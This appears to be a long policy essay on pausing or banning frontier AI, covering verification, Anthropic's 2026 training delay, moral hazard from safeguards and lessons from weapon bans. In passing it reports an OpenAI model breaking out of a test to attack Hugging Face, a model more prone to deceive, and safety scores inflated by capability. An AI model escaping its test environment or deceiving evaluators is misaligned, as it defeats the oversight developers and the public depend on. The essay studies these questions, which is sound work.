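| Significant work needed | Gathering chips in registered data centres; securing model weights; surveillance of AI research |
| No working prototype, or important parts undefined | Chips that report their location; controls built into chips or software; monitoring consumer computers; models that nobody can retrain |

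Most of the plans they studied depend on something in the last row. Even with perfect chips, an inspector could not rule out hidden copies of a model, or know whether a researcher had thought of a more efficient training method. Governments could rely partly on whistleblowers and spies, who need no new technology, but neither can prove that no secret project exists.

Barnett and colleagues also propose a simpler measure, a worldwide moratorium on making new advanced AI chips. The world's supply comes from dozens of highly advanced factories, and rival states could confirm from satellite images and electricity use that these had stopped, without inspecting what existing chips were doing. They suggest that this could delay dangerous AI by decades, possibly even without limits on research. That seems optimistic, because if training methods became three times more efficient every year, the existing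 chips could do the work of about 59,000 times as many after ten years (3<sup>10</sup>). A chip shortage would also slow research, since researchers need chips for experiments, but the claim depends on research slowing a great deal.

A halt would also require a large expansion of government power. The measures in the paper include tracking where leading researchers work and monitoring their computers. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge this drawback but argue against waiting, because controlling dangerous AI after it has spread would take far more intrusion.

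### Displacement and the end of a pause

The researcher Nora Belrose set out much of the case against a pause in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023). Among other things, she argued that in practice, a pause would probably leave out some countries and move AI research to them and to developers who cared less about safety. Amodei still makes a similar argument about authoritarian states.

In a comment on StanislavKrym's post about Anthropic's delay, Roger Dearnaley gave illustrative numbers for the choice between building AI quickly and stopping alone. If things have an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic builds AI quickly, but only 60% when a rival does, then Anthropic would make a good outcome less likely by stopping alone. This is a reasonable argument against one company stopping permanently, but it does not apply to a joint halt, under which nobody would build AI quickly. It also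 assumes that rivals would move just as fast without Anthropic, although competition with Anthropic is one reason they hurry.

How much a country loses by pausing depends on its lead. If American companies are 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, a six-week pause uses up between an eighth and a quarter of the lead, and a year-long pause uses up all of it. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei responds to worries about China by saying the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back. He supports three bills on chips and export controls for this purpose. His argument supports a short delay, but a long one would need China's agreement and verification methods that do not yet exist.

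Belrose also warned of a sudden jump in capability when a pause ends. If a ban stops large training runs but chip factories and researchers keep working, unused improvements build up. In 2025 Barnett and colleagues cited a forecast that AI computing power would grow tenfold in two years, or about threefold a year. With training methods also becoming three times more efficient over that year, the first model trained after a one-year pause could have roughly ten times as much effective computation as the last one trained before it.

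Without the pause, developers would probably have got at least that far during the year, so the pause would not make AI more capable by that date. The danger is that developers would get there in a single step, with no intermediate models, which would give safety researchers and governments fewer chances to notice a problem while it was still small. A regulator could reduce the jump by raising the limit gradually, and a moratorium on chip production would reduce it further. Limits on research would also help, but they are the hardest of these measures to verify.

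### Lost benefits and safety research

A ban also delays whatever good AI would do. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. If he is right, even a short pause could lead to many deaths.

A simple calculation shows how supporters of a pause can accept this and still favour one. Suppose AI would bring equal benefits every year for a century, and a catastrophe at the start would destroy them all. A one-year pause would lose 1% of the benefits, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than about one percentage point. But the people harmed by the delay are not the ones who would gain most. Someone who dies during the pause from a disease AI could have cured gets nothing from a safer century afterwards. It is also hard to know whether a particular pause would lower the risk by one percentage point or not at all.

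The loss is smaller if a ban covers only new frontier models. Doctors and scientists could keep using the current ones, and companies could keep finding new uses for them. This would preserve much of the benefit if current models are good enough for the work, but much less if the cures depend on stronger ones.

Belrose objected that a pause would deprive safety researchers of evidence they need, because they learn how to align models by experimenting on capable ones. This argument is weaker now than it was in 2023, because researchers could learn a lot from current models during a halt on new training.

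A safety method that works on today's models may fail on stronger ones, and researchers cannot test it on those models until they are built. A ban on dangerous research could also stop useful safety work, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product. Regulators would have to separate safety research from dangerous research, and many projects would be both.

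### Pausing only when there is evidence of danger

*Aim for Conditional Pauses* (2023), whose anonymous author worked at a major AI lab, proposed a compromise in which developers would agree in advance to stop if tests showed specified dangers, and to continue once they had adequate safeguards. Such a rule places little burden on developers while models are safe, and it lets researchers study the most capable safe models. It depends on the tests working and on developers keeping the agreement when it becomes expensive. Anthropic and OpenAI both made such promises and later weakened them.

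In his November essay, Amodei proposed that the law impose conditional pauses on everyone. CyberScoop reports that he considered limiting the computing power companies may use for AI research, but preferred blocking the training or release of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved enough. He thinks this gives companies a reason to make their models safer, since doing so lets them move ahead sooner.

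Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project prefer limits on computing power. They think the science of risk assessment is too immature to avoid contested judgements about whether a model is safe enough. A limit on computing power is much easier to check, but it slows careful and careless companies equally. Amodei's method rewards safety work if regulators can recognise it, but if they can't, companies may learn to write persuasive safety reports instead. Several bills now before Congress would give a regulator some power to block models.

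### Anthropic's delay of November 2026

Amodei also announced three restrictions on Anthropic itself, which press reports sometimes ran together.

Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Its main aims were to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports Amodei's statement that no particular incident prompted the decision.

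The company paused general release of new frontier models until it improved the classifiers that detect misuse. It had separately limited its staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring.

Anthropic will wait two weeks after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. The company calls this an experiment. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait of 60 to 90 days at first, which a qualified agency could extend.

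The waiting period is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, which then do the same. Developers could still start training the next model on schedule, so the wait should create a smaller jump than a ban on training would. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) suggests how outsiders could check compliance. The developer would file a short digital fingerprint of the model's weights with an auditor, and for a fixed number of days could use that version only for safety testing. The fingerprint would show which version the developer had and when the wait began, but not whether staff had secretly used the model during the wait, so the auditor would also need access to the developer's records.

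Forecasters have used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate what these restrictions would achieve.

| Restriction | Outcome it would delay | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week training delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days |
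| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| 60–90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60–90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) provides the estimates for superintelligence, and the others come from Lifland. The estimates assume that developers keep observing the wait as AI research speeds up. They all depend on the same uncertain model, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

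The training delay achieves so little because Anthropic's staff can spend the six weeks finding better training methods and improving existing models, and the postponed run will then benefit from what they learned. Lifland thinks the estimated effect is slightly too low, but even an effect several times larger would be only days or weeks. A waiting period does more because it applies to every new model, so the lost time adds up. Even so, researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

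Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race, which is compatible with the estimate of two or three days. The delay may erase much of Anthropic's lead over a competitor while hardly changing when dangerous AI arrives, because competitors keep working too. It also had a different purpose, and could reduce risk considerably without slowing AI at all if the company uses the time to make its weights much harder to steal.

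Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and argued that Amodei was offering to slow down to 85 when he needed to stop. Häggström assumed, for the sake of argument, that Claude would reach a critical level of capability in six more generations. A 14-day wait for each generation would add up to 84 days. That would help a company that needs a few weeks to test each model, but it is far short of the extra year or two that Amodei thought could greatly reduce the risk.

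Outsiders have some ways to check how Anthropic uses the delay. CyberScoop reports that evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture now work inside the company with access similar to employees'. Amodei said Anthropic would postpone training further if it was not satisfied with its progress by January, but the company will judge that progress itself.

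## Moral hazard: whether safeguards encourage the danger

A comparison between a ban and safeguards often assumes that people would do the same dangerous things with the safeguards as without them. Moral hazard can make that assumption wrong. R Street's *Reviewed Work* gives the example of drivers with all-wheel drive, who often take more risks in snow because they feel protected. With a dangerous capability, three groups might react in this way, and each reaction would leave different evidence:

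- *Users take more risk.* A company that trusts a model's safeguards might let it work with less supervision. To show this, researchers would compare people who got a safeguard with similar people who did not.
- *Developers build or release more.* The evidence would be a model that a company released because it had a safeguard and would otherwise have held back.
- *The public and governments lose the will to stop the capability.* The evidence would be a government that dropped a ban because of safeguards, or an experiment in which people who learned about safeguards became less willing to support one.

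The worry under the first heading is about careless users. Criminals are not much of a concern there, because a classifier that blocks their requests does not make crime safer for them.

### How large the effect has to be

A safeguard can encourage some risk-taking and still reduce total harm. Suppose it removes a share s of the harm from each risky act, and people respond by increasing the number of acts by a share g. Total harm is then (1 + g) × (1 − s) times what it was before, so it still falls if g is less than s/(1 − s).

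| Harm removed from each act | Increase in risky acts that cancels the benefit |
|---|---|
| 10% | 11% |
| 50% | 100% |
| 90% | 900% |

It takes a large increase in risky acts to cancel out a strong safeguard. But the formula applies to each kind of harm separately. If a safeguard reduces one harm but not another, s is zero for the second, and any increase in risky acts makes that second harm worse.

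### Needle exchange

A clean syringe prevents infection but not overdose, so needle exchange could have this mixed effect. *Syringe Exchange Programs and Harm Reduction* (Packham, 2022) looked for it by comparing changes in 79 American counties where exchanges opened between 2009 and 2016 with changes over the same years in counties that had no exchange.

In Packham's preferred estimate, HIV diagnoses fell by 15.4% after an exchange opened, or about one case per county per year. Opioid-related deaths rose by 21.6%. Packham puts this at about three extra deaths per county per year in one passage and nearly two in another. If these estimates are right, the exchanges did more harm than good on these two measures, since HIV is now treatable.

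The rise in deaths is also the more robust of the two results. Packham ran the analysis in 105 ways. Deaths rose in all of them, and the rise was statistically significant at the 5% level in 76. HIV diagnoses fell in 95, but only 24 of the estimates were significant even at the looser 10% level.

The main doubt is whether the exchanges caused the deaths. Counties choose when to open an exchange, and some may have done so because their drug problem was getting worse. Fentanyl, which can be 50 times as potent as heroin, was spreading across the country from 2013. Deaths rose most in rural counties and where exchanges opened after fentanyl arrived. Moral hazard could explain this pattern, since fentanyl made each extra injection much more dangerous, but the pattern could also appear if fentanyl reached those counties at about the time their exchanges opened, for unrelated reasons. In *Study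 Claiming SSPs Increase Overdoses Overlooks Nuances of Real World Drug Environments*, McKenna criticised the study for neglecting such local conditions.

Packham tried to rule this out. Death rates had not been diverging before the exchanges opened, and comparisons with neighbouring counties also showed a rise. But Packham could not observe how often people injected, which is the behaviour that moral hazard is supposed to change. Older studies found no increase in drug use, though they mostly relied on small samples and self-reports. Packham's result is a serious warning, but it needs confirmation from data on drug use.

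### Naloxone

Naloxone reverses an opioid overdose if somebody gives it in time. Because it reduces the risk of death, it would do net harm only if it encouraged enough riskier drug use to outweigh that benefit. American states passed laws at different times to make naloxone easier to get, so economists could compare states before and after the change.

Studies of naloxone access laws reached conflicting results. Doleac and Mukherjee (2022), in *The Effects of Naloxone Access Laws on Opioid Abuse, Mortality, and Crime*, found that the laws led to more opioid-related emergency visits and thefts, with no measurable net fall in deaths. In an earlier version, quoted in Reason's *Does the 'Moral Hazard' of Lifesaving Naloxone Justify Making It Hard to Get?*, they explained that each use had become less risky but people used opioids more often. Rees, Sabia and colleagues (2019), in *With a Little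 Help from My Friends*, studied death records from 1999 to 2014 and found that the laws were associated with a 9–11% fall in opioid deaths. They found no increase in recreational use of prescription painkillers.

Emergency visits are a poor measure of riskier drug use. As the health writer Jan Greene reports, critics pointed out that a person revived with naloxone is supposed to go to hospital, so more visits could mean more people survived. Doleac and Mukherjee reanalysed parts of their work and stood by their conclusions.

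Even the rise in visits now looks doubtful. In *A closer look at Doleac and Mukherjee (2022)*, Alexeev (2026) tried to reproduce the 2022 study and found wrong dates for some of the laws, invalid statistical tests and internet search data whose origin nobody could verify. According to Filter's *Replication Study Refutes Naloxone “Moral Hazard” Paper*, 15 states also lacked hospital data for some quarters. After correcting the problems, Alexeev found no effect of the laws on emergency admissions for opioids and concluded that moral hazard from naloxone "lacks empirical support".

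That conclusion goes a little too far, because some evidence contradicts it. *Systematic Evaluation of State Policy Interventions Targeting the US Opioid Epidemic, 2007-2018* found that deaths from heroin and synthetic opioids rose after states passed naloxone laws. But these deaths also rose after states set up prescription-monitoring databases and began regulating pain clinics, which may have pushed people from prescription drugs to illegal ones. Fentanyl was also spreading in those years, so it is hard to attribute the rise to naloxone.

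The most direct evidence comes from following drug users. *Injection Drug Use Frequency Before and After Take-Home Naloxone Training* found that people injected drugs no more often after learning to use naloxone, and were no more likely to use alone. One likely reason, according to *Opioid overdose prevention and naloxone rescue kits*, is that naloxone brings on withdrawal, which people who use opioids strongly want to avoid.

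Deaths can fall even if naloxone encourages riskier drug use. Suppose naloxone would have prevented 15% of deaths if nobody had changed their habits, but deaths fell by only 10%. Risky use would then have risen by about 6% (0.90/0.85), cancelling a third of the benefit. So the results of Rees and colleagues are compatible with some moral hazard, but not with enough to outweigh the lives saved.

### Solar geoengineering

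Drug studies mostly test how users react. Research on solar geoengineering, which would cool the Earth by reflecting some sunlight back into space, tests whether a partial remedy makes the public less willing to deal with the cause. Many climate scientists have worried that people who hear about solar geoengineering will care less about cutting emissions.

Merk, Pönitzsch and Rehdanz tested this in *Knowledge about aerosol injection does not reduce individual mitigation efforts* (2016), an experiment with more than 650 people in Germany. Participants could put money towards reducing emissions. Those who had learned about spraying particles into the upper atmosphere contributed more than the others, apparently because the idea alarmed them.

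Support for cutting emissions also depends on how geoengineering is described. In *Framing of Geoengineering Affects Support for Climate Change Mitigation* (2019), Raimi and colleagues gave Americans different descriptions of it. Those who read that it was a major solution worried less about climate change and became less supportive of cutting emissions. Support also fell among those who read that it was disastrous. Describing it as a small part of the solution largely avoided this drop. A developer that advertises its safeguards as a solution to AI risk could therefore weaken public caution more than one that admits their limits.

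Both experiments measured how individuals responded soon after reading a short text. They cannot show what a government would do after years of lobbying by companies that want to avoid cutting emissions. Nobody seems to have run even this simple kind of experiment for AI. Researchers could describe a model's safeguards to half of a sample and then ask everyone in the sample whether they would support a pause.

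Evidence from drug policy and geoengineering suggests that moral hazard is usually smaller than the direct benefit of a safeguard, and often too small to detect. Packham's estimates suggest it can be larger when a safeguard leaves a serious harm untouched and people respond by doing more of what causes that harm. AI classifiers could have this weakness. They make it harder for criminals to misuse a model, but they do little to stop the model itself from breaking out of a test, as an OpenAI model did when it attacked Hugging Face. If good classifiers encourage a company to build stronger models sooner, the danger from misuse could fall while the danger from the models themselves rises.

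### The doomed climber

Some philosophers think this problem could undermine most AI safety work. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, start with a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. It would be wrong to give it to her, because she will then climb higher before she falls and may die instead of breaking a few bones.

Their argument about AI has four premises:

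1. *Certain failure.* A safety failure will occur. They define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. *Getting worse.* The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. *Comparison.* We should expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if we adopt safety measures than if we do not.
4. *Common decency.* If we expect an action to make things worse, we should not take it.

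We should therefore not adopt the safety measures. Suppose that without them, an AI system fails next year and kills 10,000 people. With them, the first failure comes five years later, when AI is much more powerful, and kills a million. If failure is certain either way, the measures lead to 990,000 more deaths.

The argument does not apply to every precaution. Sterilising a scalpel, for instance, does not lead to more dangerous scalpels. The argument also does not apply to a ban. A commenter on *AI Safety*, a LessWrong post about the paper, objected that many safety advocates mainly want a pause, which would stop the growth in AI capabilities. Cappelen and colleagues mention a ban on some AI research as a possible consequence of their reasoning.

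### Three replies to the argument

*Optimism* is the view that failure is not certain. In the example, the safety measures would be worthwhile if they cut the chance of the larger disaster to less than 1%, because 1% of a million deaths is 10,000. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety measures can become this effective and stay so as AI grows more powerful. Every measure depends at some point on a person or device that can fail. Near-perfect safety also requires great precision, while almost any careless use of enormous power does damage. AI could help with safety, but its ability to protect people would not always keep pace with its ability to harm them, and even a brief lag could be enough for a disaster.

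These are good reasons to expect a failure eventually if AI keeps improving for centuries. They are weaker over a few decades, and they assume that nobody stops development in the meantime. In the example, the safety measures add five years, which governments could use to agree on a halt.

*Mitigation* means trying to limit the damage when AI fails, like putting a net under the climber. Cappelen and colleagues argue that it has the same weaknesses as prevention and may also postpone the first failure until AI is more powerful. But they concede that handles fixed to the rock might leave the climber better off. She would get higher and so fall from a greater height, but she could also grab the handles to slow her fall. Faster software patching is one such handle, because it limits the damage from any hacking model, including a rival's.

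*Holism* means judging safety measures by the total harm from all failures, not just the first. Cappelen and colleagues imagine a terrorist who plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and then a city of 400,000. You can save only the village. If you do, the first attack will kill 30,000 people instead of 2,000, but you will still have saved 2,000 lives. The same could be true of AI. Suppose that without safety measures, an AI disaster would kill 10,000 people next year, and developers would carry on until a later one killed another million. Measures that prevented only the first disaster would still save 10,000 lives.

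Cappelen and colleagues answer that nobody can be sure the later disasters will happen regardless, because the loss of the village might lead the town to protect itself. They add that if AI seems safe, it may attract more money and become dangerous sooner. They accept that the overall effect is complicated.

The second premise, getting worse, is the weakest because it assumes that a larger first disaster means a worse outcome overall. The terrorist example and the handles both challenge that assumption. Cappelen and colleagues treat holism as a challenge to the third premise, the comparison, but in the terrorist example, saving the village does make the first attack larger, as that premise predicts. The argument works only if a small early disaster would prevent a larger one later. Whether it would is a political question that the climber analogy cannot settle.

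### Accidents as a route to a ban

Cappelen and Hawthorne took up that question with Simon Goldstein in another paper, *AI Survival Stories*, which describes four ways humanity could survive the development of AI. One is a ban on research that makes AI more capable. They think an accident is one of the more plausible ways to get such a ban, because it could convince people that the danger is real and give rival governments an obvious point to agree on.

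Preventing accidents could therefore increase the risk of a later catastrophe. In their example, a safety device stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Nobody is alarmed enough to halt development, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the device and destroys humanity. They propose that safety advocates put more effort into "accident leveraging", which means using accidents and near misses to win support for a ban. They do not conclude that people should let any particular accident happen, since that accident might do little to bring about a ban.

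The historical evidence for this idea is mixed. Cappelen and colleagues cite the Hindenburg airship disaster and the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island. But aeroplanes were already replacing airships, and American nuclear construction had begun to slow around 1970. They also acknowledge that cars kill more than a million people a year and have not been banned. An accident is most likely to lead to a ban if AI clearly caused it and no simple fix would have prevented it. AI clearly caused the Hugging Face break-in, but OpenAI responded by pausing some training for two weeks and improving monitoring.

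Sterri and Skjelbred (2025), in *Automation and its Discontents*, object on ethical grounds, doubting that anyone may greatly increase the chance of serious harm for the sake of a ban that may never come and may not be necessary. A calculation shows why this objection matters. Suppose a ban would lower the chance of human extinction by ten percentage points. With about 8 billion people alive, it would save 800 million lives in expectation. Allowing an accident that kills 10,000 people would then seem justified even if it raised the chance of a ban by only 1 in 80,000. Nobody can estimate political effects that precisely, and an accident might even make a ban less likely by setting off panic or conflict. A rule against sacrificing people on the basis of such guesses is a sensible protection against error.

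Their practical objections are also strong. Companies can present a small accident as a technical fault they have fixed, while a large one may come too late to act on. There may be no warning at all, because a dangerous AI system could behave well until it was powerful enough to succeed. And it is hard to campaign convincingly on an accident if you did nothing to prevent it.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne replied that they had never proposed causing or allowing accidents, only being ready to use them. That is a good defence of accident leveraging, but their original paper also suggests that people who favour this strategy may have reason to prefer making companies pay for damage afterwards over licensing models in advance, partly because licensing is more likely to prevent accidents. Choosing a rule for that reason comes close to allowing accidents. Publishing near misses would avoid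 much of the conflict, since a well-documented near miss can alarm people without hurting anyone.

Sterri and Skjelbred would rather rely on anger about job losses. If AI replaced workers quickly enough, they argue, labour movements around the world could demand a ban on frontier research. In the short run, this might mean speeding up automation and opposing policies that soften its effects, such as income support. They recognise that mass unemployment could also bring authoritarian governments to power or increase the number of skilled people willing to misuse AI. They also admit that some people would have to hasten automation while others organised the workers it hurt, and that the plan might fail if the public found out.

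This proposal has much the same ethical problem as allowing accidents, and it would also deceive the workers whose support it needs. The history is also discouraging. Cappelen and colleagues know of no good example of labour unrest permanently banning automation in a whole field. The closest they offer is New Jersey, where drivers still may not pump their own petrol. They also point out that unrest in one country has little influence on another's policy, and that giving up AI would be harder in an economy full of it.

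### Whether safety work has sped up AI

The best-known example of safety research that helped AI companies is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare a model's answers, and training then makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer they prefer. Researchers developed the method partly to align AI with human wishes. Sterri and Skjelbred write that the method was "arguably" crucial to commercial success, but they offer no data.

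There is some good evidence that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) made models more useful. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI researchers found that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with RLHF to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. ChatGPT, released later that year, used a similar method. But companies wanted models that follow instructions for their own reasons, and would probably have found another way to make them. Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, argued in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) that training models to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. RLHF probably led to useful products sooner, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how much sooner.

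The number of safety researchers roughly limits how much their work can speed up AI capabilities. Suppose ten researchers work on capabilities for every one who works on safety. Even if each safety researcher advanced capabilities as much as a capabilities researcher does, safety work would add only about 10% to the capabilities effort. The effect could be larger if a few safety ideas were unusually valuable commercially, as training on human feedback may have been.

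Safety research can also mislead people about how much safer AI has become. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) combined many models' scores on ordinary ability tests into one measure of general capability, then checked how closely safety scores correlated with it. Several safety tests correlated strongly, including tests of truthfulness and of knowledge about ethics. A developer could therefore report progress on safety when its model had only become more capable. Other tests, such as those for social bias, had little correlation with capability. More capable models tended to look less safe on tests of dangerous knowledge.

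The models in that study are long out of date. Newer results also suggest that capability and safety can change independently. Astra attacked security systems less often in tests than its weaker predecessor, while the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra was more prone to deceive. These are one company's results on a few models. Repeating the broad 2024 comparison on 2026 models would be much more informative.

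The evidence is clearer that safeguards lead to wider release. Anthropic released Fable 5 to everybody only with classifiers attached, and in November it paused general release of new frontier models until its classifiers improved. Both decisions suggest that the company would have kept these models from the public for longer without classifiers. The US government also lifted its June order after Anthropic promised further work on security.

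None of this proves that the safeguards increased total harm. Safety frameworks are supposed to make release depend on safeguards, and a well-protected release may be safer than waiting for a rival to publish a similar model without protection. To judge whether Fable 5's safeguards increased harm, outsiders would need to know how much misuse got past the classifiers and how long Anthropic would have delayed the release without them. The evaluators who now work inside the company could gather evidence about the delay by asking, before each release, what Anthropic would do if it had no classifiers.

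## Legitimacy: what a rule says about the thing it governs

A rule can change what people think of a dangerous capability. A ban may make it shameful, while safety rules may make it respectable. People can also disagree about the rule's authority, including who had the right to make it and why anyone who never agreed to it should care. A rule can affect how people see a capability even if they reject its authority. For example, an American official may think that the Mine Ban Treaty has no authority over the United States and still find it embarrassing to send mines abroad.

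### How a weapon acquires a stigma

For most of the twentieth century, armies treated the anti-personnel mine as an ordinary weapon. *Reversing the Gun Sights* (Price, 1998) examines how campaigners made it shameful. Price considered this a hard case because governments usually decide for themselves what their security requires.

Campaigners first had to set mines apart from other explosives that armies use. Aid groups and the ICRC collected casualty figures from field hospitals and published photographs of people who had lost legs. They also used what Price calls grafting, attaching a new prohibition to one that people already accept. Campaigners argued that mines, like chemical and nuclear weapons, kill civilians as well as soldiers. Petrova (2025), in *Humanitarian Arms Control I*, recalls the phrase "weapons of mass destruction in slow motion".

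The campaign then shifted the burden of proof. Critics had previously needed to show that mines did too much harm. Now, as Petrova explains, governments that wanted to keep mines had to show that mines were indispensable, not merely useful. When the parties to the CCW met to review the rules on mines in 1995, campaigners published lists that shamed governments opposed to a ban and praised those in favour. Praise may have mattered as much as shame at this stage, because some governments wanted to lead. Belgium had already passed the first national ban that March.

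Petrova thinks the stigma also helps to explain why the United States, which never joined the treaty, mostly avoided using and exporting mines until the transfers to Ukraine in 2024. But a state may also give up a weapon because it has little use for it, and from outside this looks the same as shame. A state that wants the weapon but feels it has to make excuses is better evidence of stigma. In 1915, for instance, France justified bombing German factories by saying that they made poison gas. French leaders evidently expected disapproval, though not enough to stop them.

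By this test, the Biden administration's assurance that the mines it sent would soon become inert is evidence that the stigma survived. The stigma affected which type of mine the administration sent and how it explained the decision publicly, but it did not prevent the transfer. The five European withdrawals from the treaty suggest that the stigma was similarly limited there, since those governments still said they supported the treaty's humanitarian aims as they left.

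### Why autonomous weapons are harder to stigmatise

In 2020, the political scientists Rosert and Sauer compared the campaign against autonomous weapons with those against landmines and blinding lasers. They think the landmine campaign is a poor model for the one against autonomous weapons. A mine is a recognisable object that causes a recognisable injury, but a drone that selects its own target may look exactly like one with a human pilot, and its victims have the same wounds.

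Rosert and Sauer objected mainly to the argument that machines cannot tell civilians from soldiers. That argument worked against mines because a pressure plate will never be able to distinguish a child from a soldier, but better software could make it false for other weapons. They therefore recommended arguing that a machine's decision to kill violates human dignity, however accurate the machine is. They also suggested a duty to keep weapons under human control, which avoids defining a forbidden class of weapon.

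The blinding laser ban rested on the unnecessary suffering of soldiers, according to Rosert and Sauer (cited by Project Ploughshares), so it did not depend on harm to civilians either. But blindness is an injury everybody can imagine, while dignity is more abstract. It is not obvious that a soldier killed by an unguided shell dies with more dignity than one killed by a drone. The dignity argument is less vulnerable to technical progress, but it may persuade fewer governments.

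One of their other reasons for caution has weakened. They thought it was too early to take the issue out of the CCW because only 30 of its parties supported a ban and no influential state was leading the effort. By August 2026, 130 countries had expressed support for a binding agreement. These countries may not all want a full ban, but support has clearly grown.

Frontier AI models are even harder to set apart. Project Ploughshares calls emerging technologies of this kind "omni-use". A teacher may use a model to plan lessons while a criminal asks the same model for help with an attack. Most users know the model as a helpful product and would find it absurd to shame it or everyone who works on it.

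Stigma could still attach to narrower targets. Tools made to produce sexual images of children are already stigmatized. Campaigners could try to make certain conduct shameful too, such as releasing a model's weights without testing what an attacker could do with them. Superintelligence is another possible target, because nobody yet relies on it for everyday work. But developers may reach it by gradually improving products that people already like, with no obvious point at which those products become shameful.

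Rosert and Sauer's warning about arguments that technical progress can defeat also applies here. If the case for prohibiting superintelligence is that nobody knows how to control it, a convincing safety method would defeat that case, and many supporters would welcome that. The Statement on Superintelligence also sets a separate condition, strong public support, which would remain even if researchers solved the technical problem.

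### Rules made before and after the harm

Campaigners against a weapon that nobody has used yet have no victims to photograph. In the 1980s most governments considered blinding lasers science fiction. To make up for the lack of victims, the ICRC published a pamphlet in 1994 that compared the lasers with the gas that had blinded soldiers in the First World War. Early the next year, manufacturers advertised two such lasers for sale, and governments found the danger easier to believe.

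Waiting to ban a weapon provides better evidence, but it also gives armies time to become dependent on the weapon. Uncertainty about a weapon's military value can help an early ban, since governments may fear that rivals will gain more from the weapon than they will. In 1899, Britain refused to ratify a five-year ban on bombing from balloons, but by 1907 it supported an extension because it worried that air power would threaten its naval supremacy. France, Germany and Italy, which had made progress with aircraft by then, opposed it.

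An early rule can also influence later ones. In 1868, nineteen states renounced small explosive bullets in the St Petersburg Declaration. In the 1890s Britain began making the dum-dum, a bullet that expanded in the body instead of exploding. The government told Parliament that this did not break the declaration. That was literally true, but critics replied that it broke the declaration's spirit. In 1899 other states agreed to ban expanding bullets, some mainly to deprive Britain of an advantage. Britain accepted the ban in 1907.

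The history of bombing is much less encouraging. The five-year ban lapsed, and governments never adopted the rules on air warfare that a commission of jurists drafted in 1923. The League of Nations nevertheless cited those rules when it condemned the bombing of Spanish and Chinese cities in the 1930s. In 1963 a Tokyo court treated them as customary law in a case about Hiroshima and Nagasaki. States did not agree on detailed rules to protect civilians from air attack until 1977. The early efforts probably helped the later ones, but they did not save the people in the cities that air forces destroyed in between.

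Project Ploughshares found that weaker agreements had preceded all six of the humanitarian treaties it studied. The 1980 protocol on mines, for example, disappointed campaigners but gave them a forum to demand more. This counts against the fear that a weak rule always takes the place of a strong one. However, all six cases ended in a treaty, so they cannot show how often a weak rule is never followed by a stronger one.

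It is too late to regulate ordinary chatbots before people depend on them, but superintelligence is still at the stage blinding lasers were at in the 1980s. Campaigners have also used similar methods. In May 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, an example of what Price calls grafting. The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face gave campaigners a real event to point to, though it injured nobody and produced no photographs. An early limit on AI could be worth having even if it is too narrow, provided that governments state its purpose clearly enough for later lawmakers to extend it.

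### The claim that regulation licenses violence

Critics of the laws of war believe that regulation can legitimize violence rather than stigmatize it. During the Gulf War of 1991, the American-led coalition repeatedly cited international law to show how carefully it was fighting. In *The Legitimation of Violence* (2010), a reprint of a 1994 article, af Jochnick and Normand argue that people tend to hear "legal war" as "just war", even when an army has merely followed technical rules. They claim that states deliberately wrote those rules to put military necessity ahead of humanitarian values, and that the law has therefore made wartime violence easier instead of restraining it.

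Af Jochnick and Normand suggest that legal cover may have increased the destruction in Iraq, and report that most independent studies put civilian deaths above 100,000. Many of the deaths in such estimates came from disease after bombing wrecked power and water supplies. This partly supports their case, since a power station can be a lawful target even if its destruction later makes a city's water undrinkable. But it does not show that the coalition would have bombed less without the law. They do not condemn the effort to limit war, and think states may yet develop effective rules.

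Kieran Tinkler, a lawyer in the Royal Air Force, replied to them in the Lieber Institute's *Does International Humanitarian Law Confer Undue Legitimacy on Violence in War?* (2023). Tinkler distinguishes two kinds of legitimacy:

- *Normative legitimacy* means that an act meets legal and ethical standards.
- *Empirical legitimacy* means that people in fact accept the act.

Suppose a commander bombs an ammunition depot, hoping mainly to kill the civilians who live next to it. The attack can be lawful if the commander takes the required precautions and the expected deaths are not excessive compared with the military gain. It is still wrong under most ethical theories, so the law alone cannot give it normative legitimacy, though it may give it empirical legitimacy because the army can truthfully announce that it complied. Tinkler acknowledges that there is little scientific data on how much such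 announcements influence people. The evidence is mostly that governments keep making them, as NATO did during the Kosovo campaign of 1999.

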